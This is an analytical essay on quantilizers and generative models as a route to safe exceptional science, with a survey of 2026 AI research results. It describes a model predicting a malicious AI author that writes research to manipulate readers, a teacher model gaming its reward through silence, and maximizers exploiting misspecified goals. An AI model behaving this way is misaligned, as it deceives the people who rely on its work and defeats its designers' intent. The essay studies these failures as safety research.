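*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, describes the simplest method, which is to draw about 1/q samples and return the best. In the first case that means 91 million drafts, with a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. At 10 cents each they would cost about $9 million, which a large company could afford, but something would have to rank them. Each doubling in the number of samples adds only one bit of selection, so 91 million drafts provide about 26 bits. The essay therefore concludes that training a bigger model for longer is probably a better use of the computing power.

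A q this small also weakens a protection that MIRI hoped for. A system with a modest goal might build a maximizer to achieve it, and MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. But people do write optimization software and let it make decisions. A person might do something reckless of this kind once in a million attempts, which is too rare to matter at a q of 0.01 but far more common than the successes in either case.

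### Narrowing the prior to experts

Designers can raise s by narrowing the prior before they select. If a technical description of the problem restricts the drafts to experts, and one expert in a thousand is exceptional, w rises a thousandfold. In the table, h_top stays at 1 percent and h_typ at one in ten million.

| Who writes the drafts | w | Successes from exceptional authors | Required q |
|---|---|---|---|
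| Researchers in general | 1 in a million | 9 percent | 1 in 9.1 million |
| Experts on the problem | 1 in 1,000 | 99 percent | 1 in 99,000 |
| Exceptional authors half of the time | 1 in 2 | nearly all | 1 in 200 |
| Exceptional authors only | 1 | all | 1 in 100 |

Ordinary experts would presumably succeed more often than once in ten million drafts. If they succeeded once in 100,000 drafts, the required q in the second row would be about one in 50,000, and they would produce half of the successes.

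On the arithmetic alone, narrowing the prior to experts doesn't get around the limit on harm. If experts write one in a thousand of the broad prior's drafts, restricting the prior to them makes each of their drafts 1,000 times as likely. Selecting with a q of one in 99,000 can then make a draft another 99,000 times as likely, or 99 million times in all. Selecting directly from the broad prior needed a factor of only 9.1 million, because it could also use non-experts' successes.

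The benefit comes from knowing something about the experts. If they cause no more hidden harm on average than other people, the limit falls from 9.1 million times the ordinary level to 99,000 times. If they cause ten times as much, the limit falls to about a million times. If they cause more than 92 times as much, narrowing raises the limit. That margin seems comfortable for most sciences, though less so for a field such as virology.

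Designers also have to trust that the prompt picks out the people they want. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that asks for a good and extremely capable person. The model might continue as someone who merely believes he is good, or as a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a prompt as evidence about the world that the model uses to infer who is writing. When they gave the language model GPT-3.5 a heading for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, it wrote that no single solution existed. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just the kind of claim expected in such a report.

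A parody can also satisfy a request for a masterpiece. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a definitive textbook on alignment, with endorsements, would make a good April Fools' post. They suggest supplying more evidence, such as the document's date and web address, or detailed reviews by other people. This probably helps exclude jokes, but it is less useful for excluding serious work that is wrong.

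### Competing explanations of an extraordinary output

When a draft looks like a major discovery, an exceptional scientist is only one possible source. The draft could also come from an ordinary scientist who got lucky, from a convincing error or fraud, or from the model's idea of a non-human author. If explanation i has a weight w_i in the prior and a chance h_i of producing a draft that looks this good, its probability given such a draft is

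w_i h_i / Σ_j w_j h_j.

The first two rows below repeat the first case above. The other weights and chances are invented. The last column shows what remains after a check that catches 999 of every 1,000 errors, passes every real discovery and stops nothing from a non-human author.

| Explanation | Weight | Chance of looking like a major discovery | Share of such drafts | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
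| Exceptional scientist | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 8 percent | 47 percent |
| Ordinary scientist, lucky | nearly 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| Ordinary scientist, error or fraud | nearly 1 | 1 in 10 million | 83 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Non-human author | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 8 percent | 47 percent |

Reducing q can't improve these shares once every remaining draft looks like a major discovery, because the quantilizer multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Better checking can improve them, and in this example it removes nearly all of the errors. The remaining drafts are then equally likely to come from a great scientist or from something that isn't human.

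#### Luck

A proof found by luck is still a proof, but luck matters when a success has to be repeatable. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied systems that learn from records which actions came before each outcome, then act as if a good outcome were coming. In their simplest game, one action always gives 1 point, while another gives 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average.

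The records contain each action equally often, so a third of the players who ended with 1 point had gambled. A system that imitates those players also gambles a third of the time, and it averages −0.17 points when it could have scored 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the records of successful players leave out everyone who gambled and lost.

Paster and colleagues fixed this by grouping the records by how the players behaved, then asking for behaviour with a good average result instead of a single good result. Their system then scored the full 1 point. The equivalent for a scientific prior would be a prompt that describes an author's consistently strong work instead of one famous success.

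Selecting the best result can also favour risk-takers over more able people. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model in which firms' results follow normal curves with different means and spreads. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the widest spread, whatever its mean. For example, a researcher whose results average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 is about 4,700 times as likely to score above 6 as one whose results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A prior containing equal numbers of both would draw almost all of its scores above 6 from the risk-takers.

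In real science, citations may track merit more closely at the extreme than this suggests. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarizes a study by Liu and Tsay, who compared papers' citations with academics' judgements of their merit. The two differed most for papers with moderately high citations. The most successful papers needed both quality and early recognition, so luck without merit could bring a paper only moderate success.

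#### Non-human authors

Ordinary text gives a model reason to put weight on non-human authors. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. A record of such a game would almost certainly have come from top human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. A model that has learned this will infer from the quality of the moves that a machine played them, even if nobody asked it to imitate one.

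Raising the standard makes this worse. Suppose the designers of the system in the table ask for something so good that the exceptional scientist's chance of producing it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, while the non-human author's falls only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The two explanations were equally likely at the original standard, but the non-human one is now 100 times as likely as the human one.

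Hubinger and colleagues mainly fear that the model will predict a malicious AI that writes good research to manipulate its readers. The predicted AI need not exist, and the model need not be superintelligent, since even a poor imitation of a manipulator could do damage. They argue that this limits how improbable a request can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a one in a million probability to such an AI already existing and being able to fake whatever the designers ask to see. If the designers ask for something that humans would produce with a probability of one in a billion, the model has a 99.9 percent chance of returning the AI's work.

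If the prior gives non-human authors a weight of one in 10 million, a quantilizer that draws 91 million drafts will include about nine of theirs. A ranking that rewards impressive work is likely to put those drafts near the top.

There is little direct evidence for these inferences. When Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, it ended the article by saying that an AI had written it. But that version had also been trained further as an assistant, which may have taught it to call itself an AI. Nobody has measured how much weight a model gives to authors that might deceive its readers, so the row in the table could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

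One remedy is to train only on text from before capable AI existed. This should lower the weight on non-human authors, but it also discards recent science. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest limiting what is asked of the model. Designers could work through a list of increasingly improbable requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because a request beyond the model's ability adds risk without improving the answer. They hope careful prompting can safely reach what a group of highly capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions. That would include a great deal of exceptional science. They think asking for anything beyond that would almost guarantee that the model predicts an AI.

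### Behaviour that nobody showed

A learned prior can also contain behaviour that no plausible author would produce. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral, a language model, as the teacher in a written conversation, with a higher reward when the simulated student's replies sounded more positive. They limited how far the trained teacher could drift from the original model, measuring the drift in nats. A budget of n nats is roughly enough to make a behaviour reliable if the original model gave it a probability of 1/eⁿ. For 10 nats, that probability is about one in 22,000.

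With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually fell silent too, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This behaviour was apparently more likely under the original model than it is among people, and training reinforced it.

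Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a budget of 10 nats about 85 percent of the time, and to the one with 20 nats 89 percent of the time. A quantilizer drifts from its prior by at most ln(1/q) nats, which is 18 in the first case above and 16 in the second, both between the two budgets. The comparison is loose, because a quantilizer picks whole drafts while the trained teacher learned what to write token by token, but the selection that exceptional work might need is clearly in the range where a prior's errors can dominate.

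Most of the drift came early in the conversation, when the teacher switched to silence. Staying silent after that added little drift, and silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. A research system might similarly use its whole budget on one strange turn near the start of a project, then continue in a way that is normal under the prior given that turn.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the human that still fits the data reasonably well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Under their assumptions, it is very unlikely to give any action more probability than the real human would, so an optimizer has no overestimated probabilities to exploit. No one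 knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

The cautious imitator would also make exceptional science less likely. Suppose three models of a researcher all fit the record, and they give a brilliant step probabilities of 1 percent, 0.1 percent and zero. The imitator uses the lowest probability, so it would never take the step. Such models are most likely to disagree about rare good steps, so the rule that removes inhuman behaviour would remove many of those steps too. The system could still ask for help at that point, but the person it asks would need to know the step.

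### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with q no smaller than 0.01. In each task, the goal given to the system differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Stated goal | What the designer wanted | What a maximizer did | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Be as far to the right as possible | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
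| Hopper | Lean forward at the ankle | Hop far and stay upright | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers learned by copying only the human attempts that did best on the stated goal. Carey compared them with a system that copied all the attempts and one that maximized the stated goal.

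The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on Hopper clearly beat plain copying. Larger values of q gave no substantial improvement there, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. The theory gave a guarantee only for Pinball, because there the designer's unstated wishes could only lower the score.

The amount of data may explain some of this. The top 1 percent of the attempts is about 38 for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and only four for pinball, which is very few to learn from. People who leaned forward in Hopper also tended to hop better, so selecting on the stated goal picked out better players. These small tasks with simple networks show little about a language model that writes research, but they do show that strong selection can run out of examples long before q reaches one in a million.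 To keep one human attempt in 91 million by this method, a designer would need at least 91 million recorded attempts. A system that samples from a model avoids this requirement, but it depends on the model being accurate about things that hardly anyone has done.

### When mild selection is enough

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One reader objected to this comparison, replying that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all, in cases where the prior is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The reader also thought that the safety of the prior mattered more than the trade-off between selection and safety.

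Light filtering works well if the prior is already expert and someone can check the answers. If one draft in 200 solves a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of one in 200, so its hidden harm is at most 200 times the experts' ordinary level. About 920 drafts give a 99 percent chance of at least one solution. If the check passes one wrong draft in a million, only about one in 5,000 passing drafts is wrong.

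The same check is nearly useless in the far tail. If only one draft in 91 million is right, about 91 wrong drafts pass for every right one. Making the prior more expert therefore allows a larger q and makes the check more trustworthy.

Another reader suggested raising the prior's standard gradually. The system would keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist, and its designers would add the best results to the training data, so the model's standard for fairly good work would rise over time. No single step would need a small q. But the gains multiply, as they do when a quantilizer selects one step at a time. Ten rounds that each make some kind of work five times as likely can make it almost ten million times as likely. The essay's reply was that a smooth path could still lead from a typical human to a dangerous system.

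Filtering works best on proofs that a computer can check, because the check almost never passes a wrong answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is a general solution, because people can't state most of what they want from an AI in a form that a computer could verify. Mathematics and some software are the main exceptions. A laboratory protocol is much harder to check, because testing it often means carrying it out, and any hidden harm may happen in the process.

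## What AI systems built on human text have discovered

In 2026, AI systems first trained to predict human text solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These systems were no longer human-like priors, because their developers had trained them well beyond imitation. Models with less added training show more clearly how much of the ability came from the text.

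### Models that know only the past

If a model is trained only on text from before a discovery, its training data can't contain that discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it found general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on a *Nature* feature, describes several early attempts at such tests, which mostly failed.

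Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the lift thought experiment that had led Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta. More often the model repeated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the ideas.

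Some of Hla's models learned from more than text. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one that was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on extra physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict 19th-century physics. Whoever chose those observations knew which ones would matter, and working that out was a large part of the problem physicists faced in 1900.

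Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model with a 1930 cut-off, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents can carry wrong dates, and digitization can mix in later material.

The date-limited models are also weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text (roughly one character), where fewer bits mean better predictions.

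| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Bits per byte, text before cut-off | Bits per byte, text after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1, a modern model | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.86 | 1.21 |

At these rates, GPT-1900 gives a typical six-character stretch of text from a familiar era a probability of about 1 in 420, while Llama gives one about 1 in 35. The comparison is rough because old text may be harder to predict, partly due to scanning errors. Still, a model this poor at predicting ordinary prose was unlikely to discover relativity. According to *Introducing talkie*, talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, whereas much of the physics Einstein read was in German.

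The failures are therefore weak evidence about what a stronger model could do with the same knowledge. The test doesn't work on modern models because they were all trained on text about Einstein.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that scale won't fix this. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by generalizing from data, and nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them. He had to leap from experience to new axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally unable to propose them.

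An experiment by the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues fits this view. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about the orbits, but when they looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system. But the model learned from orbits rather than human writing, and one model's failure is weak evidence for a claim about what no language model can ever do.

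### Hypotheses compared with those of scientists

Current models can be tested on questions that are still open. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper and its scientific context, and a filter removed anything that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated up to five each. They rated novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea, returning 25,139 sets of ratings in all.

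On average, the ideas scored around the middle of the scale. The scientists did not rate each other's hypotheses this way, so the study compares models and people on the variety of their ideas but can't rank them on quality. Models that answer immediately gave very similar hypotheses for the same paper, much like the loss of variety after tuning. Models that reason at length before answering covered a wider range, but Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether it was wider or narrower than the scientists' range.

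Scientists occasionally propose that one thing has no effect on another. Every model did so less often, even those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because journals rarely publish such findings and the failed experiments behind them stay in notebooks.

The ratings also show that an idea's perceived probability of being true affected scientists' willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did, and that scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. A system that ranked ideas by scientists' preferences would learn both tendencies, which would probably have led physicists in 1907 to rate general relativity poorly.

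### Training a model's taste

Selecting among ideas requires judging them, and ordinary language models do this poorly. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69 percent of pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one that a scientist had rated as more novel.

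Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model by rewarding it for picking the more-cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, each with one paper cited far more than the other. A test answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper whichever paper came first. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6 percent. The trained model scored 83.1 percent on papers published after its training data ended.

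The judge seems to have learned more than which authors and topics are famous, because training also helped on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. But it learned to predict citations, which are a flawed measure of importance. Choosing the better of two papers is also far easier than spotting one great idea among a million bad ones.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. In 81.5 percent of cases, three other language models chose the trained model's idea over the original model's.

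Mild selection could have produced that win rate. Suppose the three models' preferences put all of the original model's ideas in a single order. An idea drawn from the top fraction q then beats a fresh idea with probability

1 − q/2,

which is 81.5 percent when q is 0.37. The training may have done more than this, since a win rate can't show whether the model now has ideas that it would never have had before. It might also have done less. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained judge for the rewards, the win rate still reached 73 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the research, and language models judged the ideas, which Bao and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust.

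Models also do worse when they are judged against the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal the experts preferred 60 percent of the time, while human researchers chose it an estimated 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, 60 percent is only about two standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

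*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research results, which take longer to get than the preferences used as a substitute for them. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed and interpreted experiments, while a separate coding model, the same one in every run, carried them out. Human experts also worked with this coding model, and models and experts alike had 40 hours of computing on one chip.

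The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per problem, and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each problem. The best of three people drawn at random from a field beats about three-quarters of the field on average, and even the best of 24 would beat only about 96 percent. The model therefore did better than good specialists, but that is far from matching a one-in-a-million scientist.

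The problems also had quick feedback, and someone else had chosen them. Most of the recent progress was in reaching a good result sooner. Between December 2025 and autumn 2026, the best models' efficiency doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts doubled only about every 15 months.

### Problems that mathematicians had not solved

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence about exceptional work.

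In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026). Mullainathan, quoted by 张, calls the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that, unlike Einstein's leap, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

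By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials. A determinant built from such a map's derivatives measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture predicts that another polynomial map reverses the first. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

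In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. One concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other the time to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The time for the first problem now grows as n^1.9992 instead of n². That saves about 1 percent for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, so the importance of the result is theoretical.

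In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

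Exceptional mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years without proving it. A system that starts from human text can therefore reach results that no human author had reached, and the abilities of the people who wrote the text don't limit what further training and search can achieve. This is also evidence against the idea that models must find an exceptional author in their training data and imitate her, since no author in the data had the proof.

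None of these systems was a quantilizer with a human-like prior as its base distribution, so their successes don't show that mild selection from such a prior would have been enough. The successes alone also can't show how often a single attempt succeeds, because that depends on the number of failures too.

Selection can move a system far from its prior even when no single choice looks extreme. If a prior writes each line of a 76,000-line proof correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets the whole proof right about once in 10^332 attempts. A system that checks each line and retries after a mistake needs a q of only 0.99 at every line, yet it makes the whole correct proof about 10^332 times as likely. The limit on hidden harm is therefore useful only if harm can come only from single lines.

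A computer-checked proof is unlikely to do harm as a whole, so mathematics is an easy case for strong selection. The problems were also already famous, and people had chosen them and stated them precisely. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician also steered the work. His guidance may have supplied some of the early moves that are hardest to find, as a good prompt does in the ten-step example.

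### What reinforcement learning adds

If training only makes a model's rare successes common, the original model could already do the same work, and a quantilizer might find it by selecting from that model's outputs. Such selection would never find any new abilities that training creates.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using a measure called pass-at-k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. (This k has nothing to do with the average hidden cost in the quantilizer's limit.) If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

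1 − (1 − p)^k.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Suppose an original model solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time, while the trained model solves seven of them 90 percent of the time and the other three never. With one attempt, the trained model solves 63 percent of the problems on average and the original solves 5 percent. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves 70 percent and the original more than 99 percent.

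Yue and colleagues also found that the original models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training had mostly concentrated probability on some of the reasoning the models could already produce and lost some of the rest. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did add new reasoning.

One reply is that pass-at-k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained model kept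 its lead on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain everything, because the original models also caught up on programming problems, where a random guess has practically no chance of being right.

Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning usually caused a model to lose more correct solutions than it gained.

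These experiments tested models far weaker than those behind the 2026 results, on problems with known answers. They can't distinguish a very small probability from zero. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of 0.3 percent, and a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability if sampling doesn't exclude unlikely words. Whether training added an ability or amplified an existing one may therefore depend on how small a probability counts as having the ability.

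A quantilizer's designers need to know how likely the original model is to solve a problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a program can check the answer, a q of one in 1,000 is enough. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that many competition problems are within that range. If the original model would prove the Riemann hypothesis once in 10^300 attempts, the proof is in some sense already in the model's distribution, but no quantilizer could draw enough samples to find it.
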